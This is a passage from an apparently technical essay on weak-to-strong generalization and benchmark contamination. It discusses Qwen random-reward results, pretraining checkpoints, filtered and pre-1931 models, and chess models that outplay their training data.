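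An evaluator could also invent a language, with its own words and grammar, and ask the student to judge which sentences are correct. The student would be able to use more of what it learned in pretraining if the grammar resembled English or Japanese than if its rules were found in no human language.

### Open problems with machine-checked answers

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data. Until recently, unsolved problems were of little use for testing models, because models couldn't solve them either. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them.

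Someone still has to check the answers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean.

A proof checker confirms that an argument is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025, OpenAI said that a model had solved ten open problems from a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. The list still marked the problems as open, so an evaluator who relied on it would have counted a literature search as a discovery.

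A new answer may still rely on known techniques. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. One concerns games in which two players who share quantum entanglement answer a referee's questions. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the players' chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but left open whether it falls exponentially. The new proof shows that it does. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his approach with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know.

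*OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in the August proofs. *Transformation* (Kakaes) notes that OpenAI's agents built on a long programme of human research when they settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A student that solves an open problem has gone beyond any stored answer, but it may have relied heavily on stored methods.

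Open problems are awkward to use in a weak-to-strong experiment because no correct labels exist at the start. An evaluator could have the weak supervisor judge many attempted proofs and train the student on those judgements. The evaluator could later use Lean to get correct labels for the attempts that someone had translated into its language, and train the ceiling model on some of these. But the translated attempts may be easier to judge than the rest, and failure to translate a proof doesn't show that it is wrong.

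### Qwen and the random rewards

A dispute over the Qwen models shows how a held-out task can change how researchers interpret a gain. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math at mathematics even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. The same training did little for Llama models. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from something else.

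In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorized the test problems, or it might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. To test for memorization, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model wrote the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
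| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. One is to find how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, which don't mention 2<sup>24</sup>, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Across MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 2.0%.

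Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions with 1 to 20 operations. They generated 1,000 problems of each length and trained models on the five- and ten-operation sets, using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation.

Many answers are long decimals, which models rarely get exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always be 0. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

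$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct answer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 scores about 0.75, and one that is 1% too high scores about 0.495.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and its average reward rose above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts per problem. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains on the five-operation problems, and these gains gradually disappeared on the longer problems. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed. Llama also improved only with correct rewards, but it never exceeded its own best of 16.

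Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains Qwen's gains from random rewards. As further evidence, they compared the models' written answers before and after training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap after random-reward training was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only 0.25 on the ten-operation problems. This difference would fit a model repeating memorized solutions. But two long calculations that differ in one early digit will differ in most later ones, so arithmetic answers may overlap less for reasons unrelated to memorization.

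There is strong evidence that Qwen had trained on MATH-500, but weaker evidence that this caused the gains, because MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than how familiar they were to Qwen. MATH-500 uses word problems with short answers and all-or-nothing rewards, while RandomCalculation uses long expressions, decimal answers and partial credit. Any of these differences could determine whether random rewards help.

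Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base model scored much worse on MATH-500 when they put the problems in the official chat format, which it hadn't been trained to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it had already reached without that format, and didn't reflect better mathematics.

### A possible mechanism for recall

If Qwen had memorized the answers, something must have kept it from giving them before the training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li et al., January 2026) proposes that training with random or wrong rewards switches on a route in the model that retrieves memorized answers.

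The first clue was perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. For Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both.

To find where this happens, they copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the base model then answered correctly. This worked well up to layer 20 but much less well from layer 21 onward. From this and several other tests, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to the signal.

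The test of this idea was to return parts of layers 18 to 20 to their original weights. Accuracy on the MATH-500 questions classed as leaked then fell from 98% to 86%. The base model had scored 78% on those questions, so restoring the weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. Accuracy on LiveMathBench didn't change.

The results support a role for these layers, but not necessarily in recall. Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions on which the model had only learned to present its answer properly. The base model also scored 78% on questions chosen because it had got them wrong, which suggests that many of those wrong answers depended on how the researchers tested it.

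Yan and colleagues treated MinervaMath as contaminated, and resetting the same layers lowered accuracy on its "leaked" questions from 88% to 72%. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems, hardly more than Llama. Either MinervaMath leaked in a form that the completion test can't detect, or these layers do something other than retrieve memorized test questions.

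A more selective test used a classifier on layer 19 to decide when to intervene. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that Qwen had newly answered correctly, and none of 130 problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. Weakening 50 neurons in that layer on the flagged questions removed only 19 of the 128 correct answers. Either the intervention was too mild to block recall, or most of the gains came from another source.

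### Random rewards as a test of ability

Mao and colleagues draw a different conclusion from random rewards. A linear probe trained on correct labels may learn the task from those labels, but random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If a model trained on them still improves, the improvement must depend on what the model already contains and on its training prompts.

They state this formally. Let $R$ be the reward for an answer, $C$ whether the answer is correct, $X$ the question and $H$ everything that has happened in training so far. If the reward is an independent coin flip, then

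$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

The reward contains no information about correctness, so replacing the answer key with a false one would not change training.

They applied this to the saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, using 1,000 arithmetic word problems generated from templates. Some of these versions came from mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused text. For each training question, the model wrote four answers, and a coin flip decided the reward for each. After 500 updates, they tested the model on 200 other problems. They repeated the experiment with correct rewards for comparison. The last two columns below give the average gain in percentage points.

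| Point in OLMo 2's training | Accuracy before | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3.9 trillion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion tokens later | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

The test problems were newly generated, so memorized answers are a poor explanation for the last gain. Mao and colleagues distinguish recalling an answer from knowing how to find one. They count using a well-known procedure to solve a new problem as generalization, however many similar problems the model trained on. OLMo's mid-training included many school mathematics problems, so the procedure was familiar.

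Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one run rose from about 20% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The random questions contained no mathematics to learn, so the instruction seems to have brought out behaviour that the updates could strengthen.

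Mean accuracy, however, fell to 17.5% across the 32 runs with the instruction. Four of them gained more than ten points, and eight ended at 5% accuracy or below. There is good statistical evidence that the instruction made the results vary more, but not that it made improvement more likely.

Random rewards have erratic effects. Across 12 versions of the model from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than ten points on average. On the puzzles about invented people, the best runs reached 81%, but in the published scores the average run ended below its starting accuracy at all four mid-training points tested.

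Reporting the best run also lets correct labels influence the result. Choosing the best of eight runs by test score uses up to three bits of information from those labels. Mao and colleagues point out that even one bit can be enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one.

The results also depend on whether scoring requires the requested answer format. In 15 mid-training runs with random rewards, the model ended with at least half of its answers right under a lenient scoring rule. Under a rule that also required the requested format, none of the 15 reached 50%, and 11 scored zero.

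Some models also answered the question and then made up another, and the lenient rule could take a number from the second one. When the researchers cut off this extra text in a separate experiment, the model from the end of pretraining scored 41.5% instead of 2.5% before any reinforcement learning, so it had much more of the skill than its low score suggested.

### What remains disputed

The two main findings seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards on new problems, while Mao and colleagues sometimes found large ones. Both could be right, because short word problems resemble OLMo's training data much more than ten-operation expressions resemble Qwen's. The number of runs also matters, because only 15 of Mao and colleagues' 96 mid-training runs ended at 50% or above, so a single run would miss such a result about 84% of the time.

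Researchers also disagree about how random rewards work. One explanation relies on clipping, which limits how far one update can move a probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never restricts its increase. Random updates would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours, including memorized answers.

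Peter Chen and colleagues argue that clipping doesn't explain the gains. They say random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it has fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that clipping isn't necessary, since some runs gained more than 30 points although clipping never took effect. But a model's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained two versions of OLMo on identical answers with identical rewards, the later version changed more, though the difference was clear for only one of the two sets of answers.

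Nobody has settled how much recalled answers, the answer format and general skill each contributed to Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Separating them would require new problems that match MATH-500 in style, length and difficulty.

### A matched weak-to-strong test

The same approach would help with weak-to-strong results. An evaluator would build two versions of a task that differ only in how familiar they are to the student, then run the whole experiment on each.

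School science could supply such a pair. In the familiar version, the student reads a short passage, a question that requires combining two facts from it, and a proposed answer, then judges whether the answer is right. The held-out version replaces each scientific term throughout with an invented word, so mesophilic organisms that make yogurt might become "dravic" organisms that make "pelm". The two versions would be equally hard for a reader who knew no science, but a student that has read about fermentation has an advantage only in the familiar one.

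The experiment would have five steps:

1. Write the questions in matched pairs, with the same sentence structure, length and number of reasoning steps. Keep both members of a pair in the same part of the data.
2. For each version, train a new supervisor on correct labels and have it label the student's training questions.
3. For each version, train a fresh copy of the student on those labels and another copy, the ceiling, on correct ones.
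4. Train a further copy on correct labels flipped at random, with the same error rate as the supervisor's.
5. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, and report the best supervisor-free baseline for each version.

The evaluator should match the held-out questions to the familiar ones by how they are built, not by how accurately models answer them, and then report any remaining difference in accuracy. If leaked text makes the familiar questions easier, matching on accuracy would mean simplifying the held-out questions, which would hide part of the leak's effect.

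Retraining the supervisor matters because a supervisor trained only on real science might label the invented version almost at random. The student would then learn little, whether or not leakage had helped it on the familiar version. The ceiling model needs retraining for a similar reason, as these hypothetical numbers show.

| Version (invented numbers) | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
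| Familiar | 60% | 78% | 90% | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Held-out | 58% | 62% | 78% | 4/20 = 0.20 |

If the evaluator used the familiar version's 90% ceiling for the held-out version, PGR would be 4/32, or about 0.13, and the fall would look larger than it was.

The size of the test matters as well. With 1,000 test questions, chance could change the student's four-point lead by about four points in either direction, so the held-out PGR could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. With 4,000 questions, the range would be about 0.1 to 0.3. (Both ranges treat the two scores as independent and ignore uncertainty about the ceiling and differences between seeds.)

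A fall from 0.6 to 0.2 is what leakage would produce, but it has other possible explanations:

- **The supervisor's mistakes may follow a clearer pattern on the held-out version.** A small model that can't follow the invented terms might approve any answer that appears in the passage, and the student could learn this habit. If PGR is similar on both versions when the errors are random, the pattern of the errors probably explains the fall.
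- **The student may need more examples.** The ceiling may have learned part of the held-out task from its correct labels, and a student with noisy labels would need more data to learn as much. Training on larger sets would show whether the held-out PGR catches up.
- **Invented words may be harder to process.** A model usually splits an unfamiliar word into several tokens. The evaluator can measure the effect by replacing terms that don't matter to the answer, such as people's names, in the familiar version.
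- **The training method may suit familiar tasks.** The confidence loss gives weight to the student's own predictions, which are likely to be worse on invented material. Plain fine-tuning on both versions would show how much this contributes.

The invented version also takes away both leaked answers and the student's general understanding of biology, which is the kind of knowledge that elicitation is supposed to bring out. A third version can help separate the two effects by using newly written passages and questions about real scientific findings published after the student's training cutoff. If PGR on this version is 0.55, stored questions and answers probably contributed little, and most of the fall comes from losing familiar concepts. If it is 0.25, the student's success on the familiar version probably depended on having trained on those questions, their answers or close variants.

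## Changing the student's pretraining

While the matched test varies the questions for a single student, an evaluator can also compare versions of one model that differ only in their pretraining, giving each the same weak labels and the same questions. If one version outperforms the supervisor by a much smaller margin than another, the difference in pretraining is the cause.

Searches, probes and membership tests can't show whether pretraining caused a student to outperform its supervisor, because they examine a single finished model. If that model represents a concept and outperforms its supervisor, its size could explain both. Changing the pretraining is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models that developers had built for other purposes, and few of these differ in only one respect.

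### Hundreds of checkpoints

The easiest way to vary the amount of pretraining is to use checkpoints saved during pretraining. Yao and colleagues repeated weak-to-strong training on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B as supervisors. The students learned to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, using one dataset on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing.

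The student showed essentially no gain over its supervisor for roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. These cover less than 3% of the run, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start of training. The student's accuracy then rose past the supervisor's and levelled off, with fluctuations. OLMo followed the same pattern.

The supervisor stayed the same throughout, which makes the early failures harder to interpret. A 6.9B model that has barely begun pretraining may be less capable than a 1B supervisor, in which case it isn't a strong student. Training the checkpoint on correct labels would measure its ceiling. If that ceiling is still below the supervisor's score, there is no gap to recover. The published curves compare the student only with the supervisor, not with this ceiling.

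Yao and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the final layer of each checkpoint, using correct labels. They compared how well the probe's accuracy and the model's ordinary evaluation loss predicted the student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the student's accuracy explained by a straight-line fit.

| Model and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
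|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. This fits the idea that weak labels work once pretraining has made the concept easy to read from the activations, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If the student is a linear head on a frozen model, as the paper describes, then the student and the probe are both linear classifiers on the same activations, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct ones. Their scores should therefore rise together whatever the source of the gain.

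The choice of checkpoints also raises the correlation. Both accuracies start low and climb during the first 50 checkpoints, and any two quantities that climb together will correlate. A harder test would use only the later checkpoints, where both accuracies fluctuate, and check whether an unusually good probe score coincides with an unusually good student.

### What more pretraining changes

A late Pythia checkpoint has trained on more advice columns, forum answers with votes beside them, and text in which people say what they found helpful than an early one has. It is also better at following long passages, and it probably represents thousands of unrelated concepts more cleanly. Any of these differences could help a student find an accurate rule in noisy labels. The checkpoint experiment shows that pretraining matters for these tasks, but not whether the student needed knowledge of the task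 or just better general features.

To help separate the two, an evaluator could run an invented task at every checkpoint alongside the preference tasks. One example is the "blicket" task, in which a made-up word decides the answer, a rule the student can't have learned in pretraining. If gains on both kinds of task appeared at the same checkpoint, general features would be the likelier cause. If the student learned the invented rule from noisy labels long before it improved on helpfulness, it probably lacked something specific to helpfulness.

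Running a supervisor-free baseline at each checkpoint would also help. Suppose the student's accuracy rises from 55% to 70% between two checkpoints, while the best label-free method's accuracy rises from 54% to 69%. In that case, pretraining has improved what the student can do without a supervisor, and the weak labels add about one point at both checkpoints.

### Why a random start fails in theory

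Yao and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a student without pretraining can't beat its supervisor. As in Awano and Suzuki's theory, the correct answer depends on one direction in a $d$-dimensional space, here called $v_*$. The student is a direction $w$, and learning means turning $w$ towards $v_*$. The argument has four steps:

1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any other. With $d = 10{,}000$, the cosine of the angle between a random $w$ and $v_*$ is typically around 0.01.
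2. From there, the signal in each example is so faint that noise swamps it. Training leaves $w$ about as far from $v_*$ as it began, even with correct labels.
3. Pretraining moves the starting point. The theory represents it by principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction lies close enough to $v_*$, the student starts in a region where the average update pulls it closer.
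4. The pull weakens as the student approaches $v_*$, but the supervisor's systematic errors keep pushing it away. Progress stops where the two balance.

The result is a bound on the student's expected squared distance from the target after $T$ steps. Leaving out a term that vanishes as $d$ grows, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_T - v_*\rVert^2 \le q_T\,(2-2\tau) + (1-q_T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

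Here $\tau$ is the cosine at the edge of the favourable region, and $q_T$ shrinks from 1 during training, so the starting distance matters less over time. The bracket is the floor. A smaller step size $\delta$ reduces its first part, which also depends on the noise $G$ in the updates and the strength $\mu$ of the pull. The second part depends on the supervisor's bias $\phi$, and changing the step size doesn't remove it.

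Step 2 applies to the strong ceiling as well as the student, so the theorem describes a model that can't learn the task from any supervisor. It explains why an untrained network fails, but it doesn't identify anything specific to weak labels.

The claim that pretraining is necessary also rests on several assumptions:

- **The target is hard to detect.** The answer has no overall linear or quadratic trend along $v_*$. The function $z^3 - 3z$ is an example. A target with a simple trend would give a random start something to follow.
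- **Examples are scarce.** Their number grows only in proportion to $d$. For a target like $z^3 - 3z$, Awano and Suzuki cite a result that a random start succeeds with on the order of $d^2$ examples. With $d = 10{,}000$, that is about 100 million examples instead of some tens of thousands.
- **Pretraining points the right way.** The direction in which the data vary most has to stand out from the noise and lie near $v_*$. A corpus whose main pattern had nothing to do with the task would give no useful start.

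Theories based on random features relax some of these conditions and obtain gains with no pretraining at all.

Yao and colleagues simulated a supervisor whose cosine with the target was 0.5 and students that started at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 did. But those two were already closer to the target than the supervisor before they trained on any weak labels. A supervisor-free baseline would have shown that this lead came from pretraining.

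Weak labels can still add something in this model. In another simulation, a student that started with a larger error than its supervisor's also finished with a smaller one, provided the learning rate was neither too low nor too high. This may be because their errors partly cancel. For example, if the student starts at a cosine of 0.4, the supervisor is at 0.5, and their errors point in unrelated directions, a student that moves halfway towards the supervisor reaches about 0.58, which is better than either. If it keeps moving, it ends up where the supervisor is. In the simulations, very long training did slowly bring the error back towards the supervisor's level.

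### Weak labels as a way of selecting a feature

In the theory of Awano and Suzuki, pretraining supplies the right subspace and weak labels supply the direction within it. The full version of their model contains many tasks at once:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(\theta_k \cdot x)$$

The total reward $r^*$ is a sum of $K$ parts, and each part depends on its own direction $\theta_k$ inside its own subspace. The student has a separate group of neurons for each part. A supervisor specialized in one task scores inputs the student generates, and training turns that task's neurons towards the right direction. The weak labels thus determine which of many partly learned features training completes.

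Weak-to-strong training leaves the neurons for other tasks close to their original directions, provided those tasks have enough neurons compared with the target task. Ordinary fine-tuning in the same model damages features that resemble the target's. Awano and Suzuki present this difference as an advantage of weak-to-strong training, but the two methods differ in more than their labels. The weak-to-strong student trains almost entirely on inputs from the target's subspace, and the method transforms the supervisor's scores before using them. Ordinary fine-tuning uses inputs spread over every direction and untransformed scores. The protection may therefore have little to do with the supervisor being weak.

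The theory also needs a good supervisor, with errors no larger than about $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of dimensions in the subspace. Ignoring constants, the limit is roughly 0.1 when $s = 100$. Apart from constants and logarithms, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's direction is more accurate than the supervisor's. The theory therefore explains how little the last step requires, but not why the student would outperform the supervisor.

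Both theories assume that the student already has the useful structure. To test whether real students depend on it, researchers have to remove something from pretraining.

### Pretraining on images without labels

Burns and colleagues used DINO models as students. These models are pretrained without category labels, by learning to match different views of the same picture. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers froze each DINO model, trained a linear classifier on top of it with 40,000 of AlexNet's labels, and tested it on another 10,000 photographs.

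| DINO student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The larger student, ViT-B/8, gained more points but recovered a smaller share of its gap. Neither student could have recalled a photograph's correct category from pretraining, since DINO's pretraining used no category labels. This is the clearest evidence from the original study that a student can beat its supervisor without leaked answers.

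The DINO result doesn't show that the student lacked knowledge of the task. DINO's developers pretrained these models on ImageNet's pictures with the labels removed, and people had collected those pictures to illustrate the 1,000 categories. A model that learns to group similar photographs will form many groups that match a category. Training on AlexNet's labels then only has to attach names to these groups, which makes it elicitation of concepts the student had already formed.

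The experiment also doesn't compare students pretrained with and without category names. Measuring how much labels in pretraining inflate the result would require pretraining the same network both ways and then training both versions on AlexNet's labels. PGR values from a different field, with different models, can't replace that comparison.

### Removing a subject from the text

Language models offer a closer parallel to SciQ, because developers can filter a subject out of the pretraining text. They do this mainly to keep open-weight models from helping someone build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models pretrained without text related to biological threats. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, these models had 6.9 billion parameters and remained resistant to fine-tuning on the missing subject after 10,000 steps and 300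 million tokens.

A weak-to-strong experiment supplies far less information than 300 million tokens of relevant text. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels hold at most 10,000 bits, and most of the questions don't state the facts needed to answer the others. If training on that much text doesn't restore a body of scientific knowledge, training on the labels won't create it. A student that answers detailed questions in such a subject after weak training must have learned most of what it knows about the subject in pretraining.

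Filtering worked much less well for toxic text and for willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models pretrained without such material didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from a small subset of documents, while broad tendencies don't depend on any particular set.

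The same distinction probably applies to the tasks in OpenAI's experiment. An evaluator could filter out the textbook passages behind the yogurt question, and other pages about fermentation, and get a student that lacks the fact. But nobody could filter out everything that helps a model tell a favourable film review from an unfavourable one, because so much ordinary text expresses approval or dislike. Filtering can therefore test whether a gain depends on stored facts, but it is a poor test of whether the gain depends on a concept like sentiment.

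Even for facts, the filter has to be thorough without removing too much else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes a lot of useful text. A filter that is too broad would make the student worse in general, and the evaluator might attribute that decline to the missing facts.

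Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning, in which a finished model is trained to forget a subject. Filtering the pretraining data gives greater resistance, though it takes more compute than unlearning. They went further than filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. At one billion parameters, the suppressed model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a filtered one to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical articles.

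The extra resistance that a safety team wants is a problem for an evaluator. A suppressed student may fail to learn from weak labels because its training made the subject hard to learn, not because it lacked prior knowledge. A student with filtered pretraining is the better control because it is closer to a model that was never trained on the subject.

### Models that stop at a date

Limiting pretraining to text from before a cutoff date removes far more than one subject. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes *Talkie*, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of compute. The pair comes close to the comparison an evaluator would want.

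Text from before 1931 contains no programs for digital computers, so programming tests how far talkie can go beyond its pretraining. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions in the prompt and measured pass@100 on HumanEval for vintage and modern models of several sizes. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small edits to an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt showed a function that shifts every letter of a message forward by five places, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to write the function that undoes the shift.

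After much more training, missing almost a century of text, including every page about programming, made surprisingly little difference. Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* page describes a version fine-tuned on 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software problems. It solved an average of 4.48% of 446 real software tasks over five runs. The modern twin was also fine-tuned on records from the same dataset and scored 5.75%, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page, a lead of about six tasks.

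Both scores are very low, however, and a test this hard can't measure differences well. The twin might have a large lead on easier tasks. The 100,000 records also showed complete working methods, and they contain far more information than the labels in a weak-to-strong experiment. The result shows that teaching can replace a good deal of pretraining on a subject. A few examples elicit little when the subject is missing from pretraining, as the HumanEval result shows.

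On general tests, talkie did about as well as its twin at basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Poor transcription of scanned text probably explains some of the remaining gap. In a controlled comparison, models trained on old books transcribed by conventional software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The twins therefore differ in the quality of their training text as well as its date.

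The cutoff isn't perfect either. Talkie has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because modern introductions and misdated documents got past the filter. Its chat version also trained on ratings and conversations from Anthropic's Claude models, so an evaluator should start from the base model.

Other date-limited models have different cutoffs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens and report reasonable language understanding. They also wrote a test of 2,344 historical events to measure the model's knowledge and check whether any of it postdates the cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on pre-1918 Polish text, describes the ChronoGPT series, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The 2016 version can't have trained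 on SciQ, which appeared in 2017, but it may well have trained on the textbooks used to create SciQ.

### A weak-to-strong test with twin students

The experiments on filtered and date-limited models used ordinary text, demonstrations or prompts, not a weak supervisor's labels. Talkie and its twin would suit a weak-to-strong test with two sets of science questions matched for length and difficulty, one on facts in print before 1931 and the other on later discoveries such as the structure of DNA. Both models would train as students on labels from the same weak supervisor.

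The evaluator should compare accuracy here, not PGR. Without the facts behind the later questions, talkie might score near 50% even after training on correct labels. Its ceiling would then be below the supervisor's accuracy, and PGR would be meaningless.

| Student (invented numbers) | Facts known before 1931 | Later discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 60% | 60% |
| Modern twin | 75% | 75% |
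| Talkie | 71% | 58% |

In this example, talkie trails its twin by 4 points on the older facts, which both could have learned in pretraining. That gap reflects bad scans and other general differences. On the later discoveries, talkie trails by 17 points, so about 13 points of the twin's advantage come from text that talkie never had. If talkie instead scored 70% on the later discoveries, and the evaluator had checked its pretraining data for documents from after the cutoff, leaked facts and answers could account for very little of its ten-point gain over the supervisor.

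## Gains that need no stored answers

If a student outperforms its supervisor on facts that its pretraining text can't contain, the extra accuracy must come from something other than stored answers. The simplest candidate is error averaging. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of the questions and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With 11 such people, the majority is right on about 92%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right on only 70%, and adding more people who share those mistakes doesn't help.

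### How imitation becomes a vote

A model that imitates these people can end up taking their majority vote. Suppose each training example shows the answer of one person, picked at random. The model fits this data best by giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who give it. On a question that two of the three get right, the correct answer gets a probability of 2/3. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, no better than any of the three. If it always picks the most probable answer, it is right 78.4% of the time.

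A setting called temperature moves a model between these two ways of answering. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% come out 69% and 31% of the time, and close to 0 the model nearly always gives the first. *Transcendence* proves that a model that matches its data perfectly can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1 if every source is equally likely to label any given input. The model can beat its best source at low temperatures, and a single source is enough if its mistakes are random. Accuracy on a yes-or-no task counts only the more probable answer, so a weak-to-strong student already has the benefit of a temperature near 0.

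That student has only one supervisor, which labels each example once, so it can't take a majority vote on any single question. It can average only across examples that it treats as alike. Random mistakes cancel out this way in the example where the made-up word "blicket" decides the answer. If the supervisor instead mislabels all the long sentences, a student that detects length as easily as it detects the word may learn to mislabel them too. Averaging needs no stored answers, but it depends on which features the student can use to group the examples.

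### Chess models that outplayed their data

The experiment in *Transcendence* used three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each with 50 million parameters and trained from scratch only on chess games. The games came from the roughly one billion that lichess.org, a free chess site, recorded between January and October 2023. One model was trained on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each game was given to the models as a string of characters, with no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings.

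To get a rating, each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass 1500.

Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions. In 100 games by the first model, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Averaging should have this effect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder in different ways at decisive moments.

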